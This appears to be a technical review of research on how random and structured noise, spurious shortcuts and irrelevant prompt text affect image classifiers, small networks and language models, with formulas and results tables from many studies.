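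A network trained on images with uniform noise recognised objects in them better than people did. But a network trained on either kind of noise was close to guessing on the other, even though the two look similar to people. Accuracy was still low, at 11–14%, when Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight kinds of image, including one of the two noises, and tested them on the other. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on the tested noise scored above 70%.

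Neither random nor structured noise carries information about the label, but unfamiliar noise can still determine a network's output. When strong uniform noise was added to images, ResNet-152 trained on ordinary photographs classified almost all of them as "bottle". A test on familiar data would miss this form of reliance on uninformative inputs.

Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, compared independent with correlated noise. Their correlated noise had the average frequency content of 800 photographs but otherwise random patterns, so it looked like clouds. It was therefore structured only in the sense that neighbouring pixels were similar, with no objects or sharp edges. They combined each photograph with noise according to

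image = w × photograph + (1 − w) × noise.

The threshold is the value of w at which accuracy among 16 categories reaches 50%, so lower is better:

| | Independent pixel noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| 8 networks trained on ordinary photographs | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People did worse with correlated noise, while seven of the eight networks did worse with independent noise. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't match the two kinds of noise for power at each frequency or for local contrast. The networks' thresholds alone therefore can't show that independent noise is inherently worse for them. But the mismatch was the same for people and networks, so it can't explain why people and most of the networks differed in which noise was worse.

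Training also changed the ranking. Jang and colleagues trained one of the networks, VGG-19, further on clean photographs and on photographs with each kind of noise. It then beat all 20 people on both kinds of noise and, like them, did better with independent noise.

The likely reason is that averaging over neighboring pixels reduces independent noise much more than correlated noise. The average of an 8-by-8 block of independent pixels varies only an eighth as much as a single pixel, whereas a cloud of correlated noise larger than the block hardly averages out. In the network trained on noise, the effect of independent noise shrank from layer to layer, while the effect of correlated noise stayed almost the same. In the original network, both kinds of noise disturbed later layers more than earlier ones. Networks can evidently learn to average out pixel noise, but they don't learn this from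 clean photographs.

This makes the *ChaosMining* result more puzzling, because its networks also trained on noise and still did worse with independent pixels. But the tasks differ, so a result from one may not apply to the other. Jang and colleagues put the noise over the object, so a network has to recover the object from the noise. Shi and colleagues put it around a clean picture, so the network only has to keep the background from affecting its answer.

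The studies also disagree about how well noise training transfers. Jang and colleagues found that training on just one of their two noises helped mainly with that noise, though training on Gaussian noise also helped considerably with salt-and-pepper noise. A version of VGG-19 trained on both noises recognised vehicles in rain, snow or fog better than the original did, and was just as good in clear weather. Unlike the networks of Geirhos and colleagues, VGG-19 had been trained on a large set of clean photographs before it was trained on noise. This may have helped, but the architectures and the exact noises also differed.

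Researchers sometimes choose the structure of the training noise deliberately. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) fits Gaussian noise to the pattern of adversarial perturbations, which are small image changes designed to fool a network. It retrains the network with this noise and finds that the structure can improve robustness. It builds on earlier work in which noise modelled on rotations of some images made a network more robust to rotations of others. In both cases, the structure helps because it resembles a change that the network will face later.

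### Noise of equal power

Two studies controlled noise power better and measured where in an image noise does the most harm. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise to low-contrast grey photographs at one of seven levels of detail (octaves of spatial frequency), from broad blotches to fine grain. At each strength, the noise had the same power in every octave. They measured how much noise in each octave reduced accuracy to 50% for 14 people and 76 trained networks.

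People were sensitive to a band about one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The networks' bands ranged from 2.3 octaves (a factor of about five) to almost 6 octaves (a factor of more than 60). Depending on its level of detail, noise of the same power can therefore harm a network but not people. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial perturbations, made the band even wider. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks with narrower bands might be more robust, but they haven't shown that narrowing the band improves robustness.

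Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, instead varied whether the noise was on the object or the background. They used outlines of the objects in about 5,000 test photographs from ten classes and added Gaussian noise at seven strengths. If a_bg is a network's accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg its accuracy with noise on the object, and ā the average of the two, then

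relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)).

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so the measure runs from −1 to 1. For example, accuracies of 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object give 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. A negative value means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

Most networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background. But for ships and some other classes, noise on the background often did more harm. Adversarially trained ResNets were the most sensitive to the background relative to the object. Transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise got stronger, while ordinary ResNets changed little.

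Adding the same amount of noise to each pixel puts more total noise on a large background than on a small object, so Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with the same total noise on each region. The results were similar. They also used GradCAM, a common attribution method, to map the areas that each network relied on. The maps overlapped with the objects about equally for all the networks, so they did not show the differences seen in the noise test.

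Noise on a background can do harm by hiding information that the network uses or by adding false patterns, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two. For ships, the first seems likely, because the maps often highlighted water and coasts, which are good clues in ordinary photographs.

### Backgrounds that predict the label

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues studied backgrounds that correlate with the label in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They sorted photographs from ImageNet into nine classes, such as dogs, birds and fish, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for random guessing.

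To test whether ordinary networks use this information, the researchers pasted each object onto a background from another photograph of either the same class or a random class. Both versions are cut and pasted, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of the background's class. Random-class backgrounds lowered accuracy by 13–22 percentage points for networks trained on the nine classes, and by 6–14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet.

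Xiao and colleagues then trained a network on the images with random backgrounds. The backgrounds were still real photographs of grass, water and sky, but they no longer predicted the label. The new network scored only 15% on backgrounds alone, and it beat the ordinary one by 17 points on objects with random backgrounds. It did somewhat worse on the original photographs, where the background helps predict the label. The backgrounds were as structured as before, so removing their correlation with the label was enough to remove most of the network's reliance on them.

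An unfamiliar background can also lower accuracy without suggesting any particular class. *Time for a Background Check!* (2020) replaced the backgrounds in test photographs with plain white or with textures. Accuracy fell to 85% with white and 74% with textures on the Caltech101 collection, and to 75% and 46% on VOC12. The networks had trained on ordinary photographs, so part of the drop may come from losing useful backgrounds and part from the new ones. White and textured backgrounds both replace the original completely, so the further drops of 11 and 29 points with textures must come from the textures themselves.

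The difference between random and systematic noise also matters for label errors. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) found that image networks were robust to random mislabelling, but their accuracy collapsed at high rates of systematic mislabelling. Suppose that 60% of cat pictures have the wrong label. If the errors are spread evenly over nine other classes, "cat" is still the most common label for cats, at 40% against about 7% for each of the others. If all the wrong labels are "dog", then "dog" is the most common label, and the network learns to classify cats as dogs.

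### When structure matters

To judge how much harm noise will do, it is more useful to ask whether it predicts the label in training, whether it resembles the signal, and whether it changes between training and use than to ask whether it is random or structured. Xiao and colleagues give strong evidence that correlation with the label matters, because they changed the correlation and kept the kind of background the same. There is also strong evidence that changes in noise between training and use matter, although Jang and colleagues show that robustness sometimes transfers to new noise.

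The evidence is more mixed on whether noise is harder to handle when it resembles the signal. Correlated noise with the frequency content of photographs was harder for people and for the network trained on noise. But most networks in *ChaosMining* handled flowers better than static, even though flowers look more like CIFAR pictures. Resemblance probably matters most when a network has to separate the signal from the noise or find it among similar patterns, and less when the signal is clean and always in the same place.

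A refrigerator's hum should do little harm to a network that recognises spoken commands in a kitchen if the hum is equally common behind every command in the training recordings. If people mostly say "timer" while a pan is sizzling, the sizzle becomes a shortcut for recognising that word. A second person talking is harder to ignore because the network has to distinguish the command from other speech. If the owner moves the device to a car, even steady engine noise unrelated to the commands could cause errors, because the network never learned to ignore it.

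## Experiments in which a true feature competes with a shortcut

In a photograph of a cow on grass, the animal and the background both indicate "cow", so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network used. To find out, researchers build datasets in which two features predict the label. They control each feature's *predictivity*, here the share of training examples in which it matches the label, and its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. The less predictive feature is the shortcut. After training, they test the network on examples where the two features indicate different labels, such as a cow on sand.

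### Early tests with shapes, textures and colours

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, drew ten simple features on black backgrounds: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. Each class was a pair of features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle. They divided the 45 possible pairs into nine datasets of five classes, so that each feature appeared in one class of each dataset. They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and then tested it on images that combined features from different classes.

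Wolff and Wolff scored each feature by the share of its test images that the network assigned to that feature's class. The scores rose roughly in line with the number of pixels a feature covered. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the ranking reversed. Shapes, textures and colours of similar size scored about the same. The blue circle's score fell when its hue varied at random, when its colour moved closer to the green circle's, and when it was missing from some training images of its class.

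They then re-examined a well-known finding that networks trained on ImageNet classify by texture rather than shape. The images behind that finding combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, but the texture also filled the background. Of the original images that a ResNet-50 classified by either shape or texture, it classified 21% by shape. Removing the texture from the background raised this to 66%, and also halving the object's size raised it to 88%. The network was the same throughout, so it relied on texture less than the original images had suggested.

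These tests can't show whether a network relies on a feature too much. A circle with a variable hue predicts the class less reliably, so even an ideal classifier would give it less weight. Wolff and Wolff didn't calculate how much less.

### Comparison with an optimal classifier

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated two numbers for each example, a core feature and a shortcut, whose averages depended on the label. The sign of the core feature matched the label in 90% of examples, and the sign of the shortcut matched it in 90% or fewer. They multiplied each number by its own fixed random pattern of 100 values and added the two results to form the network's input. Scaling up the shortcut's pattern made the shortcut more available, meaning easier for a network to extract, without changing how often its sign matched the label.

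The noise in the two features had a correlation of 0.6. If μ_c and μ_s are the distances of their class averages from zero, in standard deviations, the optimal classifier weights the features in the ratio

core : shortcut = (μ_c − 0.6μ_s) : (μ_s − 0.6μ_c).

Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to distances of 1.28 and 1.04, so the core feature should get about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. Magnifying a feature makes no difference, since the classifier can undo it.

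Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. They scored each network's reliance on the shortcut relative to the core feature, then subtracted the optimal classifier's score to get what they call *shortcut bias*. The bias is zero when a network relies on the shortcut as much as the optimal classifier does, and in one example it was 0.53. With enough magnification, networks relied mainly on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. At a predictivity of 85% and a magnification of 64, the bias grew with the number of layers.

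Networks with linear neurons showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh neurons was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues support this with an analysis of very wide two-layer networks. In a linear network, sensitivity to a feature doesn't depend on the feature's scale, whereas a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of scale and μ. The proof uses an approximation of the exact kernel, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure. The analysis therefore establishes the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

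### Altering how visible a shortcut is

Hermann and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 on 1,200 Waterbirds photographs. The type of bird matched the label in 99% of them, and the researchers varied how often the background matched the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much more steeply than it did for an optimal classifier.

They also altered the backgrounds without changing their predictivity. They scaled the bird from 5% to 95% of the image size, removed between one and eight of nine background patches, turned the background grey, blurred it or added noise to it. They did at least 500 training runs for each type of change. Larger birds and less informative backgrounds improved accuracy on the mismatched images. The trend was similar when they trained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet.

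The optimal classifier in this comparison has an advantage because it is given the type of bird, while the network has to infer it from the pixels. Suppose a network trained on 1,200 photographs can recognise the bird in 75% of new ones, and the background matches the label in 90%. When the bird the network recognises and the background suggest different labels, the background is usually right. Some of the network's apparent excess reliance on the background may therefore be reasonable, given how poorly it recognises birds.

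*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) provides cleaner evidence. The researchers blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit almost always indicated the class in the training data but was random in the test data. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, using either a faint digit (25% opacity) or a strong one (75%).

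| Error of ResNet-18 on the test data | Faint digit | Strong digit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with random digits | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Trained with digits that indicate the class | 11.3% | 25.3% |

The strong digit barely obscured the photograph, since the error with random digits hardly changed. It was as predictive as the faint digit but caused about three times as many extra errors. The other three architectures tested showed the same pattern. If the faint digit is still legible, an optimal classifier would treat the two digits alike.

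### Noisy parities

A *parity* is a feature whose complexity is easy to set. For example, if only the first and third bits of a three-bit string matter, the parity is 1 when an odd number of those two bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The parity of 110 is 1, and the parity of 101 is 0. With two relevant bits, parity is the same as XOR.

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained MLPs and small transformers on features defined by the parity of about half their bits. The network must learn which bits matter. There are 6 possibilities for 4 bits, 70 for 8 and 924 for 12, so longer features are less available. To make a feature 85% predictive, Paren flipped one of the bits that matter in 15% of examples, which makes the parity wrong in those examples.

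In the main experiment, one feature always had 8 bits and a predictivity of 85%. The other had 6, 8, 10 or 12 bits and a predictivity from 50% to 100%, in steps of ten points. Paren arranged the errors so that whenever the more predictive feature was wrong, the other was wrong too. So when the two disagree, the more predictive one is always right, and the optimal rule is to follow it and ignore the other.

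With 80,000 or more training examples, both architectures used the better feature in every case. They relied on the fixed 8-bit feature when the other feature's predictivity was 80% or less, and on the other feature when its predictivity was 90% or more, even if it had 12 bits. An optimal predictor would switch at 85%. With fewer examples, the transformers were slightly better at using the fixed feature when the other was noisy, and the MLPs were usually better at using a feature that was accurate but complex.

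The transformers needed more training steps as the dataset grew. When Paren limited them to 10,000 steps, those trained on the largest datasets learned neither feature. The two architectures also differed in learning rate and regularisation, and the transformers had about 35 times as many weights as MLPs of the same width, so the comparison is rough.

Both architectures did much worse when one perfect feature competed with five weak ones, each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the weak features would be right 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted almost all the training labels but struggled to use the perfect feature once it had ten or more bits. With the same number of examples, both could learn even a 16-bit perfect feature when it was the only feature.

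The simplest weak features did the least harm. When each had two bits, the networks failed only once the perfect feature had 14 bits. The availability of the weak features therefore does not seem to fully explain the failures, which may come partly from memorised noise. Longer weak features add more random bits to the input, and a network can use these to memorise examples.

### When a simpler rule fits noisy data better

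Noise in the inputs can change which rule is best. Suppose the label is 1 only if three bits are all 1, and noise then flips each bit with 30% probability. Even when the noisy string is 111, the original was 111 only 34% of the time (0.7³). The best rule for noisy strings therefore ignores the input and always predicts 0.

*Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks trained on noisy strings learn the rule that produced the labels. The labels came from the original strings and had no errors. The paper compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time.

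| Rule | Training examples | Is it also the best rule for noisy strings? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3 or 5 bits among 20 to 50 | 2,000 | Yes | The median transformer was close to optimal and beat the best of 300 LSTMs |
| Parity of 4 bits among 20 | 5,000 | Yes | Some transformers learned it, but hardly any LSTMs did |
| Random rules on a few of 10 bits | 5,000 | Often not | Transformers were near optimal on noisy strings but often had the wrong rule |
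| A "trap" rule on 8 bits among 14 | 10,000 | No | Transformers moved towards a simpler rule, and LSTMs memorised |

A network that has learned the right rule can still have low accuracy on noisy data. If noise flips 10% of the bits, the correct four-bit parity predicts the label correctly for only 70% of noisy strings. Peters and colleagues therefore counted a parity as learned only if the network reached 95% accuracy on clean strings.

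In the trap, the true label is 1 if exactly three or four of the eight relevant bits are 1, and noise flips 20% of the bits. The true rule is right 62.0% of the time on noisy strings, while a rule that also outputs 1 when there are two ones is right 62.4% of the time. This second rule is also simpler by the researchers' measure, because changing one of the eight bits alters its output 33% of the time, compared with 44% for the true rule. However, it is wrong on about 11% of clean strings.

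The trained networks scored roughly 50–60% on the noisy strings. The transformers' answers moved towards the simpler rule. The LSTMs' answers resembled a lookup table of the training examples, so they failed by memorising noise. When Peters and colleagues added a penalty for simple rules, transformers could learn the true rule, but only within a narrow range of penalty strengths.

These tasks contain no shortcut. They show that a network can lose the true rule because a different rule predicts the noisy data better, and even an optimal predictor would make the same switch. In the trap, the difference in accuracy between the rules is tiny, so the transformers' tendency towards simple rules probably mattered too.

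### How few examples can teach a shortcut

A network can learn a shortcut that is rare in its training data. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1.

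With a strong pattern of random pixels, three marked examples among 50,000 or 60,000 were enough for a significant increase on all three datasets, and in some cases one was enough. Patterns spread over the whole image generally had more effect than small ones in a corner. Accuracy on unmarked images hardly changed, staying between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST across all the networks, so an ordinary test would not reveal the shortcut. The digits are easy to recognise, which shows that networks can learn a rare shortcut even when the true signal is strong.

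Yang and colleagues found a less consistent effect with natural photographs. They removed every training image with a certain setting, such as autumn, and then put back a few that all showed one type of object. Adding back ten such images, less than 0.02% of the training set, significantly increased mistaken predictions of that object in five of nine trials. In the artificial tests, weight decay and random noise added to the inputs reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

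### What remains after the network learns the core feature

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tracked two-layer networks as they trained on a constant supply of new examples. In one test, the core feature was a parity of ten bits and the shortcut was a parity of four. Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more, but even shortcuts nearly as complex caused some delay.

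In their analysis, the delay depends on λ, the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the push towards the core feature shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) of its normal size, which is 36% when the shortcut is right 90% of the time and 4% when it is right 99% of the time. The networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at 99%, but with limited data they may never learn it that well.

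Separate groups of neurons learned the core feature and the shortcut. When λ was high, the shortcut neurons kept their weights after the network had learned the core feature. Those weights faded when agreement was about 60%.

The training loss accounts for this. Suppose the core feature adds γ_c to the score of the correct class, and the shortcut adds γ_s when it is right and subtracts γ_s when it is wrong. The loss is lowest at a positive γ_s, however large γ_c is. If the shortcut is right on a fraction λ of the training examples, the best γ_s is log(λ/(1 − λ)) when γ_c is zero, and it falls towards half that value as γ_c grows. At 90% agreement it falls from 2.2 towards 1.1, and at 60% from 0.4 towards 0.2.

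A leftover shortcut score of 1.1 doesn't change the answer on a clear image where the core feature contributes 10. But if the image is so blurred that the core feature contributes only 0.5, a misleading shortcut decides the answer. A network can therefore pass a conflict test on clear images and still follow the shortcut on blurred ones.

Some methods look for exceptions among the mistakes of a partly trained network, on the assumption that the network learns the shortcut first. Qiu and colleagues also found that when both features consisted of steps of increasing difficulty, the network learned them at the same time, and these methods identified the exceptions poorly.

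Tsoy and Konstantinov investigated which layers make a network rely on a shortcut, using digits, Waterbirds backgrounds and the link between gender and hair colour in CelebA. They divided each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on data with the shortcut and the others on data without it. When the shortcut was very common, training only the last layer on data without it removed 67–88% of the extra error. The earlier layers evidently kept most of the information about the core feature, which helps explain why last-layer retraining works.

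The earlier layers contribute to the problem by making the shortcut easy to use, and the last layer then gives it too much weight. When the earlier layers were trained on clean data and only the last layer was trained on data with the shortcut, almost none of the extra error appeared for digits and backgrounds, and at most 18% of it appeared for CelebA.

### Whether a weak signal is enough to cause excess reliance

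A signal can be weak because it is small or because it is unreliable. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments with two numbers, only the relative scale of the features matters, so shrinking the core feature has the same effect as magnifying the shortcut. Nonlinear networks then rely on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would. This is fairly direct evidence that when a signal is reliable, its small size alone can cause networks to rely too much on a shortcut.

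Unreliable signals are harder to study because the optimal classifier changes as well. With the shortcut's predictivity at 85%, the formula for the optimal weights gives the following shares:

| Predictivity of the core feature | Shortcut's share of the optimal weights |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 85% | 50% |

An experimenter who made the core feature noisier and saw more reliance on the shortcut would need to subtract this shift from the increase. Hermann and colleagues kept the core feature's predictivity fixed within each type of experiment, so they didn't measure how much of an increase would remain. But their analysis of ReLU networks suggests that noise makes the bias easier to trigger. When the core feature's predictivity is 90%, a shortcut with twice the core feature's scale has more influence if the shortcut's predictivity is above 74%, and this threshold falls to 66%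 when the core feature's predictivity is 80%.

Paren's experiment with two competing features comes closest to a direct test. With at least 80,000 examples, neither architecture switched to the feature that was 85% predictive when the better feature's predictivity was lowered from 100% to 90%. In simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, however, large models relied too much on the shortcut when the core feature was noisy.

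Memorisation could explain the difference. Those simulations had only about 300 exceptions to the shortcut, few enough for a large model to memorise. Paren's two features have at most 20 bits between them, and 80,000 examples contain thousands of exceptions, so learning the better feature is much easier than memorising every exception. If this is right, a noisy signal causes excess reliance on the shortcut mainly when exceptions are few and the network is large enough to memorise them.

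## Experiments with irrelevant text in language models

In the experiments on images and tables, researchers mostly put the irrelevant features into the training data. With a language model such as GPT-5.5, they put irrelevant text into the *prompt*, the input given to a model after training. The weights no longer change at that point, so these experiments test whether the model uses text it should ignore. Researchers can easily measure this reliance by asking the same question with and without the extra text.

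Most of the added text is uninformative, but the model may have learned to use it during training. Exam questions rarely mention a disease or a number that is irrelevant, so treating every detail as a clue works well on ordinary questions. This shortcut fails when someone adds a stray remark.

### From school mathematics to reasoning models

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to school mathematics problems, and accuracy dropped sharply. Telling the model to ignore such information helped, as did sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) used "NoOp" clauses, which sound like part of the problem but don't affect the calculation. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, report that accuracy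 fell by up to 35% in the first of these tests and up to 65% in the second. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that training on problems with strong distractors improved accuracy, even on problems unlike those used in training.

These losses are out of date for models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that such models kept high accuracy on the 2023 problems, even when they reasoned at length. The researchers therefore built new tasks to find out when longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one setup, they asked the model for a certain amount of reasoning. In the other, they let the model choose the length, sampled five answers per question, and compared the answers with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

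The simplest task states that you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five distractors, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the distractors were statements about probabilities, and to about 80% when they were Python code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less. With five probability distractors, DeepSeek R1 was right in 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest. Its accuracy did not drop this way when the researchers requested answers of a particular length, so confusion may have caused its long answers rather than resulted from them.

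### Predicting grades from lifestyle data

Gema and colleagues also used a public dataset of students' lifestyles and grades. For each of 500 students, the prompt listed features such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level, and the model had to predict a grade between 0 and 10. Study hours had the strongest correlation with the true grade, at 0.73.

Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave only slightly too much weight to features other than study hours. As it reasoned longer, its predictions correlated less with study hours and more with features such as sleep and stress, and its error grew. These correlations are imperfect evidence of reliance, because the features may correlate with each other. But the students were the same at every reasoning length, so correlations among the features cannot alone explain the change. If the predictions had only become more erratic, their correlations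 with all the features would have weakened.

When the researchers requested longer reasoning, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini consistently got worse, and DeepSeek R1 partly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 showed no clear trend, and Qwen3-32B improved. When the models chose how long to reason, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse.

Worked examples largely solved the problem. Gema and colleagues added 8 or 16 other students with their true grades to the prompt, which lowered every model's error. With these examples, Opus 4's predictions tracked study hours closely at every reasoning length. Requesting more reasoning no longer changed the error of eight of the nine models, but it still increased o3-mini's. The models' reasoning suggests that the examples helped because the models looked for the most similar students among them and based their predictions on those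 students.

Without examples, the prompt doesn't show how the features relate to grades in this dataset, so the model has to use associations from its training text, where sleep and stress plausibly matter for grades. These associations work like shortcuts, but a few examples are enough to correct them here because the true relation is strong. Sixteen examples would help much less with a feature that explained 1% of the variation in grades.

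### Stray remarks in medical exam questions

Vishwanath and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text distracts language models, using questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o wrote an irrelevant sentence for each question, using a term from one of the wrong answers. Some sentences used the term in a non-medical sense, such as a patient whose zodiac sign is Cancer. Others applied it to someone other than the patient, such as an aunt's friend with low blood sugar.

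Accuracy fell by between 1.3% and 17.9%, depending on the model and the type of sentence. Proprietary models lost just under 4% on average, and general open models lost almost 11%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were among the most robust. Neither further training on medical text nor telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made a significant difference overall, although the instruction had helped with the mathematics problems. In one failure, GPT-4o described a patient's joke about "single-stranded DNA" as a hint and chose the matching answer, as it might if it treated every detail as a clue. Even passages retrieved from a standard medical textbook lowered the accuracy of most models. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) added similar wording to neurosurgery questions, and every tested model lost accuracy.

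In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on nine newer or similar open-weight models, which lost 7 to 13 percentage points. They also built a harder version, MedQA-TD. For each question and type of distractor, a language model wrote up to 24 candidate sentences, and the researchers kept the one that most strongly pushed a reference model towards a wrong answer.

| Accuracy | No distractor | Original distractors | Harder distractors |
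|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 63.4% | 50.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 77.5% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| Phi-4 | 70.9% | 63.4% | 50.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.3% | 65.2% | 51.9% |

Reasoning reduced the loss, but much of it remained. The last column shows something close to a worst case because of how the researchers chose the sentences, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a typical irrelevant sentence. The models are also small, with 8 to 27 billion weights, so the results can't be assumed to hold for the largest models.

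Hong and colleagues then blocked the model's attention to the added sentence, so the model could not use it when processing later text. Average accuracy across four models rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, about what they scored without a distractor. When the added sentence pointed to the *correct* answer instead, accuracy was 78.5%. The models evidently used the sentence as evidence whether it pointed to a right or wrong answer. Simple repetition may contribute, since language models tend to give higher probability to words that have already appeared in the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) studies this effect.

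The networks contained information that could have helped them ignore the distractor. Hong and colleagues compared each sentence's internal representation with that of the rest of the case. In 78–93% of the questions where the distractor turned a right answer wrong, it fit the rest of the case worse than any other sentence did. They used this finding to build a remedy that blocks the most influential sentence only if it also fits the case poorly. The remedy raised the accuracy of three models by 17 to 23 points on the harder questions, but lowered accuracy by about 2 points on questions without a distractor.

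### Random text and text that resembles the question

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of distractor on eleven tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9% with a random document, 20% with an unrelated chat history and 38% with text written to resemble the question. This average is a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight. An ordinary average of the same scores falls by 29% with the question-like text, from 80.2 to 57.0.

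The loss also varied a lot by task. With question-like text, Gemini's score fell from 88 to 83 on competition mathematics, but from 87 to 37 on a task that requires combining facts from several documents. In that task, text that resembles the real sources may supply a plausible wrong fact. A model that uses this fact is then partly making a mistake about which source to trust, rather than failing to ignore irrelevant material. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) provides a separate benchmark for false medical claims in the prompt.

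Lee and colleagues found that models became less accurate on noisy prompts as they used more reasoning. Giving the models tools such as search and a calculator improved their results on clean prompts but worsened them on noisy ones, because errors from the distractors carried over into later steps. Rewarding a model during training for identifying the helpful information made it more robust than rewarding only correct answers.

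### Tables and news in the prompt

A language model can also make predictions from a table pasted into the prompt. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 this way, without tools. When one column contained the answer, the model found and copied it almost perfectly, even with up to 60 other columns in the table. So the model can ignore many columns when one is obviously enough.

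Claude did much worse when it had to combine columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced the columns of 11 datasets with random mixtures of them and varied the number of mixtures. The eight conventional methods did as well or better with more columns, while Claude's accuracy fell. With about 16 or more columns, it usually did no better than always guessing the most common class. The same happened when they spread two informative columns over as many as 64 mixtures.

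Each of these extra columns contains part of the signal, so the experiment shows that the model fails to combine many columns, not that it relies on useless ones. Neither test covers a few weak columns among many useless ones. In Hu and Ghelichi's tests, TabPFN, a specialised model for tables, stayed accurate with hundreds of useless columns. *Robustness is Important* (2025) found that general language models' predictions from tables changed under variations irrelevant to the task, which hardly affect conventional methods.

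There is less direct evidence on news. In a control test in *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), five balanced articles per question shifted small open models' forecasts and made them less accurate. For stock returns, *Exploring the Synergy of Quantitative Factors and Newsflow Representations* (2025) lists spurious relations learned from less relevant text as an open problem.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

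In the strongest models tested in 2026, irrelevant text has little effect on average accuracy. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, added up to five unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, to chest X-ray cases. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%, while that of the older open model LLaVA 1.5 fell from 79% to 66%. Contradictory text is still a serious problem, as GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18% when the report came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. But a report is normally strong evidence about the X-ray, so this drop does not show reliance on irrelevant text.

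Irrelevant text can strongly affect individual answers while barely changing average accuracy. Suppose the text lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 50% on five questions out of 100 and raises it from 50% to 90% on five others. The average stays the same, although the text strongly affects ten questions.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for such changes by putting about 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of made-up words before exam questions. They asked each question 20 times with the made-up words and 20 times without. Two sets of 20 answers can differ by chance, so they estimated how much of the difference was due to chance and subtracted it from the last two columns below. The results are for MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions, with reasoning switched off.

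| Percentage points | Change in average accuracy | Average change per question, up or down | Average loss on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The extra text affected almost completely different questions in each model, so nobody could list them in advance. Questions that a model answered inconsistently without the extra text tended to be affected more, but the inconsistency didn't predict whether the text would help or hurt.

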